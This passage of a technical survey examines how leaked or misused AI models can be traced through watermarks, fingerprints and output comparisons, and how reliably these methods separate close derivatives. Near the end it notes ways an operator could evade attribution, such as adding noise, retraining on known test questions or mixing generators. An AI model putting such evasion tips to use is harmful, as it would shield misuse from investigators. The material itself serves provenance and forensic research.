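Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. He blamed an employee of an early-access customer and described the leaked model as "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". If this is correct, Mistral determined which checkpoint had leaked, which customer's copy it was, and that one of that customer's employees was responsible.

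Mensch did not explain in his statement how Mistral identified the customer. The watermark could have identified the customer if each copy carried a different one, but a watermark shared by all copies would show only that the model was Mistral's. "Watermarked" could also refer to a signal in the text the model generates. Mistral may also have relied on access logs or an admission. It had given the model to only "a few selected customers", so it had a short list to check.

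Users discussed the watermark on the model's Hugging Face page, in a thread titled *Might consider attribution*, which VentureBeat says Mensch appears to have started. One user asked whether the leaker had quantized the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given partners the model in quantized form. The reply cited no source, but it fits Mensch's description of the leaked version as quantized and watermarked.

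By then, according to the thread, people had converted the weights back to a higher-precision format several times, and others could train on the result. An individual mark that survived these changes would still identify the customer whose copy leaked, but not whoever made or ran a later derivative.

Mensch also wrote that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, which places it in Meta's Llama 2 family. A fingerprint inherited from Llama 2 could have linked the model to that family but not to Mistral.

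*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites both leaks to argue that proof of ownership is not enough, because it cannot identify which licensee leaked a model. The leaks support this argument. Meta's ownership of LLaMA was never in serious doubt, and the open question was who had released it. But the leaks do not show that identifying the leaker requires a separate mark in each copy, since a personal download link may have been enough for LLaMA and Mistral's evidence is unknown.

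Liu and colleagues also assume that an attacker may steal the weights, for example through a weakness in a supplier's systems. In that case, an individual mark would correctly identify the licensee whose copy leaked, but that licensee would be a victim rather than the leaker.

### Cases that begin with misuse

Investigators of both leaks had the model's files, but an investigator of a criminal service normally has only its outputs. The published findings on these services have been correspondingly less specific. Sophos linked Luciferus to Qwen, and Simonovich linked another criminal chatbot to Mixtral, but neither finding identified a specific derivative within the model family.

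Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This finding identifies a type of tool but does not establish which model made a particular image or who ran that model.

Distribution records are also less useful in these cases. Meta and Mistral had given their models to approved or selected recipients, so they could start from a list of those recipients. The developers of Qwen and Mixtral published their weights for anyone to download, so even a confident match to one of those families does not narrow the search to a short list of people who had the model.

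## Experiments on fingerprints that pass to every derivative

Unlike investigators in a criminal case, researchers running a controlled experiment know which model descends from which, so they can measure how often a fingerprint identifies a model correctly. The best methods are correct close to 100% of the time. But most of these experiments test whether the fingerprint identifies the model's family, so they count a match with any descendant of the protected model as a success.

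### What the scores measure

Shao and colleagues built the LeaFBench benchmark from seven foundation models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. It contains 149 models, some of which differ only in their system prompt or sampling method. Thirteen of them serve as source models, and pairing each with all 149 gives 1,937 pairs. A pair is labeled 1 if the second model is a known derivative of the first, and 0 otherwise. Two models fine-tuned from the same source therefore get the same label when paired with it, and no pair tests whether a method can tell them apart.

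The usual summary score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A method that gave every Llama 2 derivative a score of 0.9 and every other model 0.1 would have an AUROC of 1 for recognising the family. But if an investigator used those scores to rank the true source against its siblings, every comparison would be a tie, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

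On LeaFBench, the two methods that compare weights directly scored 0.994 and 0.995. One of them, which measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, scored 1.000 both with Qwen2.5-7B as the source and with that model's instruction-tuned child as the source. The gap between derivatives and unrelated models was also almost the same in both cases (1.753 and 1.756 on Shao and colleagues' scale). A method can therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing a parent from its child.

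The four black-box methods did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, they detected only 23% to 36% of the derivatives. An investigator who can only send prompts to a criminal service may therefore be unable to identify even the model family, unless the developer embedded a stronger signal before release.

### One embedded mark for many products

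The Fingerprint Vector method provides such a signal and copies it across a product range. As described earlier, Xu and colleagues isolate the change that marking makes to a base model's weights as the vector τ = θ_marked − θ. They then add it to a derivative with weights θ′:

θ′_marked = θ′ + λτ

The factor λ sets the strength of the mark and is normally 1. The derivative must have the same architecture and base, so that each number in τ lines up with the right weight. The addition itself needs no training.

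Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger, one made of rare text, such as classical Chinese, Japanese and random characters, and the other of word fragments that rarely appeared in the base model's training data. The earlier Llama 2 results, in which 62.5% to 100% of the rare-text triggers worked, came from five of their own fine-tunes and three public ones. They also marked one derivative each of Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a small DeepSeek model, and every trigger of both kinds worked in all five. The DeepSeek derivative is "abliterated", meaning that someone has suppressed its refusals, so it resembles the models that criminal services advertise.

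The mark also has to survive later changes to the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two marked derivatives further, using LoRA and public instruction datasets. The triggers made from rare word fragments stopped working completely in every case. The rare-text triggers survived better in some cases than in others, as these selected results show. "Direct" means the researchers trained the pairs into the derivative itself, and "vector" means they added τ.

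| Further training data | WizardMath, direct | WizardMath, vector | Mistral-Instruct, direct | Mistral-Instruct, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 10,000 examples | 100% | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | 100% | 37.5% | 25% | 100% |

The ShareGPT results are opposite for the two models. With only one derivative from each family, we cannot tell whether the family, the particular derivative or chance explains this. Pruning did less damage. At least 87.5% of the triggers of both kinds still worked in the pruned versions of WizardMath.

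Transferring a fingerprint can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Mistral-Instruct's average on ten benchmarks fell from 59% without a fingerprint to 43% with the rare-text vector and 41% with the other vector, though WizardMath's hardly changed. A developer might accept a loss of one or two points to protect a product, but probably not 16. Xu and colleagues call the method harmless because a transferred fingerprint reduces accuracy no more than one trained directly into the model.

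The method is attractive because the developer creates the fingerprint once and can then "transfer unlimited times", as Xu and colleagues put it. Every transfer puts the same triggers and responses into another product, so the fingerprint cannot show which product a suspect service runs.

Giving each derivative a different vector would fix this, but the developer would have to fine-tune the base model once for every vector. A family of 1,000 derivatives would need 1,000 training runs, and the method was meant to avoid that repeated training. With eight triggers per vector, an investigator might also have to send 8,000 prompts to a suspect service, and each extra set of triggers would add another chance of a false match.

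Combining vectors would require fewer training runs and triggers. Ten vectors allow 2^10, or 1,024, different selections, so the developer could give each of 1,000 derivatives its own selection with ten training runs and 80 triggers. But Xu and colleagues added only one vector at a time, and the accuracy losses from several could accumulate. A missing vector would also be ambiguous, because the developer may never have added it or later fine-tuning may have erased it. If fine-tuning erased it, the remaining vectors could match the wrong derivative.

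Neither version helps identify individual derivatives that other people make, because the developer can add a vector only to weights it holds. A private fine-tune would carry the same mark as the product it started from and every other fine-tune of that product.

### Intrinsic fingerprints

Intrinsic fingerprints need no preparation, and the white-box ones are very good at identifying a model's family. Xu and Sheng computed the refusal-based fingerprint described earlier from about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. To identify a derivative, they compressed its fingerprint into a 512-bit code and looked for the base model with the most similar code.

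The 76 derivatives that they assigned to six families without error were quantized, adapted, fine-tuned or merged models, mostly popular ones from Hugging Face. None were pruned, and a test with heavily pruned models would probably have produced some errors. In a separate comparison, the code of a pruned Llama derivative scored between 0.08 and 0.16 against five of its relatives, while some pairs of unrelated models scored up to 0.125.

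Xu and Sheng also compared relatives with one another, which few of these studies do. A quantized version of Llama 3.1 8B and an adapter-based safety model from NVIDIA scored 0.95 on the uncompressed fingerprint, although different groups made them for different purposes. A medical fine-tune and a merge from the same family scored 0.78. These scores confirm that the models are related, but they are little help in identifying which of two close relatives a service is running.

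Xu and Sheng suggest treating a drop in a model's refusal fingerprint score as a sign of tampering. Two Llama derivatives with deliberately broken safety training scored only 0.47 and 0.50, still far above unrelated models. Such a drop could narrow a family to its uncensored members, but there may be many of them. A distilled Llama derivative also scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against four of its relatives without any such attack, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean that someone tampered with the model.

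*AttnDiff* measures how a model's attention, the degree to which each word draws on the others, shifts when one word in a sentence changes. In a typical pair of prompts, one states that parallel lines "never intersect" and the other that they "always intersect". The method subtracts one attention pattern from the other and summarises the difference in each part of each layer with three numbers. It repeats this for 60 pairs and compares two models' results on a scale from 0 to 1.

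Pairing each of the 36 Llama 2 derivatives with each of the 33 unrelated models gives 1,188 pairs. The AUROC of 0.988 means that the derivative scored higher in all but about 14 of them. Scores barely differed among the derivatives. Six fine-tuned models scored between 0.986 and 0.999 against Llama 2, although their fine-tuning ranged from 5 million to 700 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The scores of Vicuna, a chatbot, and WizardMath, a mathematics model, differed by 0.0001.

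The scores were not this uniform at an earlier stage of the design, when the researchers compared ordinary attention patterns without the subtraction. The two most heavily trained derivatives scored only 0.51 and 0.29. The subtraction raised both scores to 0.99, making the method better at recognising the family by removing variation that might have helped to tell its members apart.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds a fingerprint in a model's random values before training. The researchers tested it on true descendants of a base model and on descendants of another base that started from different random values, then trained both groups on the same data. They could still identify the true descendants by the fingerprint. Since all fine-tunes of one base model inherit the same starting values, this test could not show that the fingerprint can tell them apart.

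*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* expresses its reliance on inheritance as a formula. If the source model's log-odds for a chosen answer are at least Γ, and a derivative's are lower by at most ε, the derivative gives that answer with probability at least σ(Γ − ε), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. If Γ is 4 and ε is 1, the minimum is about 95%. Any two siblings within this limit give the answer between 95% and 100% of the time, so seeing it once favours one over the other by a factor of at most 1.05. A smaller ε makes the method work better for the owner but also brings that factor closer to 1.

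For image generators, Chen and colleagues tested 25 documented relatives of known base models and recognised family membership with an AUROC of 0.92. They needed only sets of generated images, which is closer to what an investigator would have. But the fingerprint partly follows the decoder, the component that turns a model's internal representation into pixels. When they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the decoder from version 2.1, all 24 sets of images matched version 2.1. Images from three newer models still matched their original family after a similar treatment. An operator could therefore change the apparent family of some models, though not all, by replacing one component.

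### When several parents leave marks

Merging complicates any claim about origin because one model can carry marks from several owners. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *MERGEPRINT*, designed an embedded fingerprint to survive it. The owner can't know which models someone will later merge with the marked one, so the method trains the mark on an imitation of a merge:

θ̃ = θ_b + α(θ_o − θ_b)

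Here θ_b is the base model, θ_o is the owner's model and α is the owner's share, which Yamabe and colleagues set at 10%. If the mark works in this diluted model, it should also work in a real merge where the owner's share is at least 10%.

Researchers put one fingerprint in WizardMath and another in Llama 2's chat model, then merged both with Vicuna, which had none. They used four merging methods and four sets of proportions, making 16 merged models with two fingerprints each. For 30 of these 32 fingerprints, the trigger produced the planted word every time. For the other two, where WizardMath's share was 10%, it did so 93% of the time. Two older fingerprints almost disappeared from two-model merges once the fingerprinted model's share fell to half or less.

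Both owners could therefore make a correct claim to the same model, but each could prove only that it contains some of their work, not that it is their model. The marks don't show how much each parent contributed, because a 10% share and a 45% share gave nearly the same result. They also don't reveal Vicuna's part. If the harmful ability came from an unmarked parent, an investigator following the marks would find only developers who had nothing to do with it. Someone could cause this deliberately by merging a small share of a marked public model into their own.

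Finding both marks would narrow a family to models that descend from both WizardMath and the chat model. All 16 merges fit that description, and apart from the two slightly lower scores, the marks do not distinguish one merge from another.

*AttnDiff* shows that a match with several parents can easily mislead. One merged model scored at least 0.95 against each of three parents. A simple comparison of weights gave about 0.999 for each, which is possible only if the parents' own weights are nearly identical. All three are fine-tunes of the same Mistral model, so much of the similarity may come from that shared ancestor. Another model, FuseLLM, scored 0.996 against Llama 2 and about 0.79 against OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its weights closely match only Llama 2's. It learned from the behaviour of OpenLLaMA and MPT, so it is their student rather than their derivative.

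MergePrint can distinguish some related models. Yamabe and colleagues tried the triggers on seven unmarked models from their merging experiments, most or all from the Llama 2 family, and none produced the planted word. This works because they marked individual derivatives after these had branched off from the base model, and trained each trigger not to work on that model. The mark also survived fine-tuning on a public instruction dataset and pruning of half the weights, so models built from the marked derivative would share it.

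### Watermarks trained into open weights

Checking any of the language model fingerprints discussed so far requires access to the suspect model, or at least the ability to prompt it. A text watermark can be detected from the text alone, which may be all an investigator has. In an open model, the watermark has to be in the weights so that users cannot simply switch it off.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, present a method for this called OpenMark. A small extra network uses the preceding ten words to give every possible next token a positive or negative score. The researchers train both networks together, the language model to favour high-scoring tokens and the extra network to use patterns that the language model can learn. The owner releases the language model but keeps the extra network. To test a text, the owner averages the scores of its tokens and checks whether the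 average exceeds a threshold that only about 1% of human-written texts reach.

The results below are for Llama 3 8B and passages of 200 tokens.

| Change made after watermarking | Passages detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 79% to 91% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 84% to 89% |
| Merging with the unmarked original, 30% share | 60% |
| Merging with the unmarked original, 50% share | 28% |
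| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 43% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 17% |

Earlier methods faded faster and detected at most 14% of passages after the equal merge. Xue and colleagues assume that a real owner would keep the unmarked original secret, in which case an attacker could not perform this exact merge. An attacker could still merge with an unmarked relative if one were public. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal, and the detector caught 32% of passages after another model had paraphrased them once.

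A weak watermark can identify the family if the investigator has enough text. At a detection rate of 17%, about 17 of 100 passages from one service would test positive, compared with about one in 100 from an unmarked source. That would be strong evidence of the family if the passages were independent, but it would not distinguish between derivatives with similar detection rates.

Xue and colleagues also gave separate watermarks to three unrelated models, Llama 3, GPT-J and Phi-2. Each detector flagged 91% to 92% of passages from its own model and at most 1.3% from the others, so the watermarks can distinguish model families. Derivatives of one watermarked release share the same watermark and detector, so only the strength of the signal can differ between them.

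Signal strength does not reliably identify a derivative. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked Llama 3 on mathematics and, separately, on programming. The detector found the watermark in 43% of passages from each version after 300 steps, and in 17% after 1,500. An investigator could perhaps infer from the detection rate how much further training a derivative had received, but not whether that training was in mathematics or programming.

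## Telling relatives apart from their outputs alone

Someone investigating misuse usually has a collection of harmful texts or images and perhaps an account on the service that produced them. *Witness Overlap* (Li et al.) subtracts the parent model's contribution, but this requires the weights. An investigator without them can only compare the suspect model's outputs with those of candidate models. These comparisons often find the right family but are much less reliable when the candidates are closely related.

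### Testing for descent against control models

Nikolić and colleagues start from the observation that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text as its parent would. They send the same random prompts to the suspect g and a possible parent f, and compare only the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model would answer "be". For T prompts, the agreement rate is

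μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T.

This rate means little by itself, because unrelated models sometimes agree and heavy fine-tuning lowers a child's agreement with its parent. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which resemble the candidate but are not the suspect's ancestors. For each control, a z-test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a lead as large as the candidate's.

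Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 34%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so the 6-point lead is nearly five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Holm-Bonferroni method is the less strict correction for multiple tests mentioned earlier. With ten controls, it sorts the ten probabilities from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/10, the second below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The candidate counts as a descendant under this test only if it passes every comparison.

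The version of the test for several candidate parents, described earlier, ranks candidates and controls together by how much they agree with the suspect. If a control ranks first, the test identifies no parent. Otherwise, the top candidate must pass the corrected comparisons against every other candidate and every control.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 10 base models and the other with 57 smaller ones, along with hundreds of derivatives. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parent-child links the test reported were correct, and it detected 80% to 90% of the true links. The true parent had the highest agreement rate in 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second.

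Adding prompts found more of the true links but also produced more false ones, because a larger sample reveals slight similarities between models that are not parent and child. The statistics limit the risk that a lead is due to chance, but not the risk that a real similarity has a cause other than direct descent.

All the candidate parents in these experiments were base models, so the choice was between families. Siblings would be harder to separate. If a suspect agreed with one sibling on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with another on 39%, the difference would be less than one standard error. Even if the difference stayed at one percentage point, about 13,000 prompts would be needed to make it statistically significant.

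Better prompts could reduce that number. Nikolić and colleagues also selected prompts on which the base models tend to disagree, which cut the agreement between the two most similar models from 64% to 16%. They found that 500 such prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. They did not try to select prompts that separate siblings.

### Ranking close relatives

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, use more information from each answer. They gave 32 open models from nine families the same 250 probes, mostly unfinished statements such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked as the likeliest continuations. They compared two models' lists, A and B, by their Jaccard overlap:

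J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two lists of 20 tokens that share ten contain 30 different tokens, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The similarity of two models is the average overlap between their lists across the 250 probes.

To test whether this could find a parent, Wu and colleagues used five of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek published the starting model for each, so the right answers are known. The researchers ranked 33 candidate parents by similarity to each distilled model.

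| Distilled model | True base | Closest other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | R1-Qwen-14B (0.24) |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) |

The true base ranked first or second every time, whereas guessing would put it there 6% of the time. It ranked first only once, for R1-Qwen-7B. That result is notable because someone going by size and tokenizer would have chosen the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B over the mathematics model that DeepSeek used.

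Each of the two Instruct models in the table is a sibling of the distilled model it is compared with, since both descend from the same base. Only these two comparisons included a sibling among the candidates, and the sibling ranked above the parent both times. A popular base can have hundreds of derivatives, so the parent might rank far lower in a realistic list of candidates.

Quantization could confuse the ranking further. By this measure, compressing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 4 bits changed it about as much as instruction training had changed its base model. The 4-bit copy had an overlap of 0.82 with the original, and the original had an overlap of 0.81 with the base model.

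These scores also come from a layer near the end of each model, which an outsider cannot read. When Wu and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on the final output, a pair of models from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups 90% of the time, and 87% of the time using only the top five tokens. Some services provide ranked lists of tokens, but many return only the generated text, so an investigator would have to estimate the ranking by asking the same question many times.

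### Similarity without descent

Wu and colleagues found that two models can be as similar as parent and child without either descending from the other. Their main evidence comes from three sizes of Pythia, research models that were trained on identical data but share no weights. After subtracting the overlap that two models show even on mismatched probes, the researchers measured an average similarity of 0.35 among the Pythia models, 0.33 between three of the distilled models and their own bases, and 0.17 in pairs with no documented relationship.

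The averages of 0.35 and 0.33 come from only three pairs each, so the difference between them means little. But the pattern also appears in models from other projects. GPT-NeoX-20B and two RWKV models were trained on the Pile, the same public text collection as Pythia. Measured on final outputs, each group scored 0.43 against Pythia, even though RWKV uses a different type of architecture. Unrelated pairs scored 0.15.

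Similar ability does not seem to explain this. Two Pythia models had already reached a similarity of 0.25 after only 0.7% of their training, when they could answer about 2% of the factual probes used to measure knowledge.

Shared training data weakens any inference from similarity to descent. If heavily retrained descendants and models with the same training data both tend to score about 0.34, that score gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps distinguish descent from shared data. An investigator who ignored shared data could accuse a developer whose model was never involved.

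The danger is smaller for lightly altered models than for heavily retrained ones. Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version had an uncorrected score of 0.81, far above the same-data averages of 0.45 to 0.51. R1-Llama-8B scored only 0.29 against the model it started from, lower than the 0.40 between GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, which OpenAI and Meta trained separately on related data.

Few developers train two base models on identical data, but makers of derivatives often use the same public datasets. Two people who fine-tune the same base on the same examples could produce models that resemble each other more than either resembles the base. A control model trained on the same data would expose this problem, but the investigator would have to know what that data was. Nikolić and colleagues similarly warn that independently developed medical models may answer alike because their subject leaves little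 room for variation.

Text collected through a public interface can mislead in the same way. Wu and colleagues sampled the first token of DeepSeek-V3's answers and compared it with the first tokens from 13 smaller models. Two of the R1 distillations matched DeepSeek-V3 on 85% of the probes, but so did InternLM, a Chinese model that is not an R1 distillation, and two Qwen3 models matched it on 86%.

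### Choosing between two known models

Modarres and colleagues studied the easier task of telling which of two known models wrote a given text. They collected answers to 799 prompts, trained a classifier on the answers' layout, grammar, wording and meaning, and tested it on answers to prompts it had not seen. The Llama results described earlier, 61% to 72% correct compared with 50% for guessing, are near the bottom of the range.

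| Pair | Texts assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, two releases | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled student | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B and 32B | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Mistral Small and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94% |
| Mistral NeMo and its distilled student | 99.6% |

Closely related models can still be easy to tell apart, but part of the difference can be presentation, which is easy to change. Accuracy in distinguishing Mistral NeMo from its student fell from 99.6% to 88% when another model paraphrased their answers.

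Most of these pairs differ in size or generation, so they are not siblings made from one base model. For a closer comparison, Modarres and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics problems, then varied each adapter's strength by multiplying its weight change, ΔW, by a factor α from 0 to 1 in seven steps.

Using one kind of evidence at a time, the classifier distinguished the adapted Llama models from the original 58% to 60% of the time on average, and the adapted Qwen models 68% to 70%. It told neighbouring strengths apart 51% to 53% of the time for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen.

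The two adapters for each model were trained on different sets of mathematics problems, so comparing them would have tested whether the classifier could tell siblings apart. But the experiment compared each version of an adapter only with the original model and with the next weaker version of the same adapter.

Subtracting what relatives have in common can help with text as it does with weights. Modarres and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, averaged the lists for the candidates' answers to the same prompt, and subtracted that average from each list. Accuracy rose to 84% for Qwen3 14B and 32B and to 93% for the two Claude models. But this requires every candidate's answer to the same prompt, so the researchers treat it as a diagnostic rather than a method for attributing a single text.

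Telling two models apart, even reliably, is much easier than identifying one model among thousands. If a classifier is right two times in three, each verdict doubles the odds in favor of the model it selects. Because wrong verdicts cancel some of the right ones, the odds in favor of the true model double about once every three texts. Reaching 95% certainty when there is one equally likely rival requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 13 texts on average. With 999 such rivals, it requires odds of about 19,000 to 1 over each, which takes about 43 texts.

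This estimate assumes that every rival is equally easy to exclude and that errors on different texts are independent. If the classifiers can tell the closest sibling apart only 52% of the time, reaching the same certainty takes roughly 3,000 texts. The investigator also needs sample outputs from all 1,000 models to train the classifiers, and has none from private derivatives.

### System prompts and chat templates

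A real service usually puts a user's request into a chat template, the fixed formatting that separates instructions, questions and answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested how much the template affects attribution on 56 public checkpoints from seven families. Each family contained a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six other derivatives.

Changing the input format hid most of the resemblance between parent models and their derivatives when Zhang and colleagues tested the agreement rate used by Nikolić and colleagues. When every model received plain text, the rate separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.988. When each model received its recommended format (plain text for base models and chat templates for most derivatives), the AUROC fell to 0.556, little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues left out the comparison to control models,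 so the full test's AUROC might fall less.

Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording matter less. From 3,000 exam questions, it selects 40 that the source model consistently gets wrong. The source model must keep choosing the same wrong option when the options are reordered, preferably by a wide margin, and an unrelated model must seldom choose it. The suspect model then answers each question with the options in four different orders. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source model's mistakes.

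Stemma reached an AUROC of 0.967 and detected 88% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the seven instruction-tuned models in 11 other settings, including new system prompts, instructions to play a teacher or Stephen Hawking, requests for step-by-step reasoning, added documents and different levels of randomness. Across all settings, the AUROC was 0.995 and Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs. Ordinary changes to a service therefore don't necessarily hide which family its model belongs to.

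The method can also separate families that share a brand name. Three of the seven families started from different Qwen models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its base model on 39 of 40 answers, while Qwen3-1.7B matched it on only ten. For a service like Luciferus, such a test might narrow "Qwen" to a particular base model.

Stemma would identify the family but not the individual sibling, because it counts a match with any family member as correct. It also favours questions where the source's top answer leads by a wide margin, since fine-tuning is less likely to change those answers. This removes the borderline questions, on which siblings are most likely to differ. An investigator could look for borderline questions instead, but would need access to each sibling, and a new system prompt might also change the answers.

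### Light and heavy changes to image generators

LineagePrint, Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting method for images, needs only a set of pictures. It keeps the detector features (described earlier) that best separate a set of registered generators. It then averages them over 8 or 16 pictures and finds the registered generator with the closest average.

In the earlier results, light descendants and merges nearly always matched the right base, and heavily restyled models almost never did. It is harder to predict which derivatives will match in newer families. FLUX.1-lite, a compressed version of FLUX.1-dev, matched its base in 96% of sets. AWPortrait-FL, a fine-tune, matched in 4%, and FLUX.1-Krea-dev, a variant of the same base, never did. LineagePrint assigned most of the sets that failed to match to another registered generator, which could send an investigator to the wrong developer.

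To place a merge between its parents, Chen and colleagues treat each fingerprint as a point and calculate

t = ⟨f_q − f_u, f_v − f_u⟩ / ‖f_v − f_u‖²,

where f_q is the merge's fingerprint and f_u and f_v are those of its parents. A value of 0 corresponds to parent u and 1 to parent v. The merge positions given earlier are values of t for mixtures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DreamShaper-8. The formula measures position only along the line between the parents, so an unrelated model could have the same value. It can help to estimate the proportions of a merge whose parents are known, but it does not prove that a model is a merge.

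A shared style can also make unrelated image models produce similar outputs, much as shared training data can with text models. When Chen and colleagues used CLIP features instead, two anime models made from different base models were closer to each other than to their own bases.

Image size also affects matching. When SDXL produced images at 512 pixels, none of its sets matched its own registered fingerprint. Registering base models at the smaller sizes largely solved this for the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families, where 182 of 192 sets from four relatives then matched the right base. Someone who has only images from the internet may not know their original size.

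### Unknown models, short samples and operators who adapt

A classifier like the one Modarres and colleagues trained always names one of its candidates, even if the true source is missing. They acknowledge that real cases may involve unknown models. The test by Nikolić and colleagues can decline to name a parent, but if the true parent is missing, it can also choose one of that parent's relatives. Wu and colleagues suggest that a narrow lead for the top candidate may be a sign that the true base is missing. When they removed the true base and its closest relatives from the list, the top two candidates differed by less than 1% in four of five cases. But for R1-Qwen-32B, the lead was only about 2% even with the true base on the list, so they do not offer a reliable threshold.

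Chen and colleagues tested LineagePrint on 29 generators that were not among its 12 registered ones. Given sets of eight images, it flagged 66% of the sets from unregistered generators as new and wrongly flagged 2% of the sets from registered ones. Seventeen of the 29 were relatives of a registered model, and for seven of these, LineagePrint attributed most of the sets to that registered relative. A light derivative can therefore be mistaken for its parent without being flagged as new.

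LineagePrint can also group images from unknown generators. In a test with 19 such generators, it assigned 76% of later image sets to the right group. An investigator could use this to connect incidents before anyone has identified the model behind them.

Small samples make every comparison weaker. The AUROC for distinguishing registered from unknown image generators was 0.89 with eight images and 0.63 with one. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on paraphrased, unformatted text from eight models of different families. It was right 22% to 27% of the time with 50-word excerpts and about 50% of the time with full responses, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They did not repeat this test on close relatives, which would presumably need longer texts to tell apart.

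Accuracy also depends on the type of text. On prompts unlike those used in training, the classifier identified 95% of texts giving arguments or advice but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of summaries combining several sources. A phishing email adapted from a real company's message is closer to a rewritten passage than to an open-ended essay.

Zhang and colleagues tried only ordinary system prompts, and none included an instruction to ignore safety rules, as a criminal service's prompt might. They also tested only for family membership. Wu and Modarres compared close relatives but kept the prompting fixed. It remains unclear whether a system prompt could make two siblings look alike, or make one model look like two different ones.

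Operators may also try to avoid identification. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test on models whose makers were not trying to evade it, and they note that someone who knew the method could add noise to the outputs. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator does not detect the test questions or alter the answers to them. Because their questions come from a public exam set, an operator could train a model to answer such questions differently, which would be harder if the questions were private.

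Another possibility is to send requests to several models in turn. LineagePrint assumes all images in a set come from one generator. When two of the eight images came from a different generator, its false alarm rate rose to about 26%.

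## Telling relatives apart when the weights are available

An investigator sometimes obtains a suspect model's files, for example when police seize a server, a hosting company cooperates or the model leaks. The first step is to compare the files' hashes with those of published models. If none match, the operator may still have taken a published derivative and trained it a little further or compressed it. In that case, comparing the weights can reveal much more than comparing outputs.

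### What remains after subtracting the base model

A derivative's weights equal the base model's weights plus the update its maker added. In *Witness Overlap*, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between siblings' updates and found a median of 0.0006. Two random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, and a single weight matrix often has more than a million entries. Most siblings' updates are therefore about as unrelated as random vectors, so an update is nearly unique to its derivative.

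If an operator privately fine-tunes a published derivative, A, the suspect model's update still contains A's update. Even if the operator's change is ten times as large as A's, the cosine similarity between the suspect model's update and A's is about 0.10. That is more than 100 times the typical value between siblings, a margin that comparing outputs does not provide.

### Working out which model came first

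A high cosine shows that the suspect and A share part of their history, but not which came first, because the value is the same either way. The suspect could descend from A, A could descend from the suspect, or both could descend from an unpublished model.

Li and colleagues find the order by bringing in a third member of the family, which they call a witness. They pick one checkpoint, a, as the viewpoint and calculate the cosine between the changes that lead from it to two others, b and c:

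C(a; b, c) = ⟨θ_b − θ_a, θ_c − θ_a⟩ / (‖θ_b − θ_a‖ ‖θ_c − θ_a‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the products. The double bars mean the size of a change.

Take a parent p with two children, i and j, whose updates are u_i and u_j. Let ρ be the cosine between the updates and λ = ‖u_i‖/‖u_j‖ the ratio of their sizes. Seen from the parent, the score is simply ρ. Seen from child i, the change leading back to the parent is −u_i, and the change leading to the sibling is u_j − u_i. Both contain −u_i, so they usually point partly the same way. Substituting them into the formula gives

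C(i; p, j) = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

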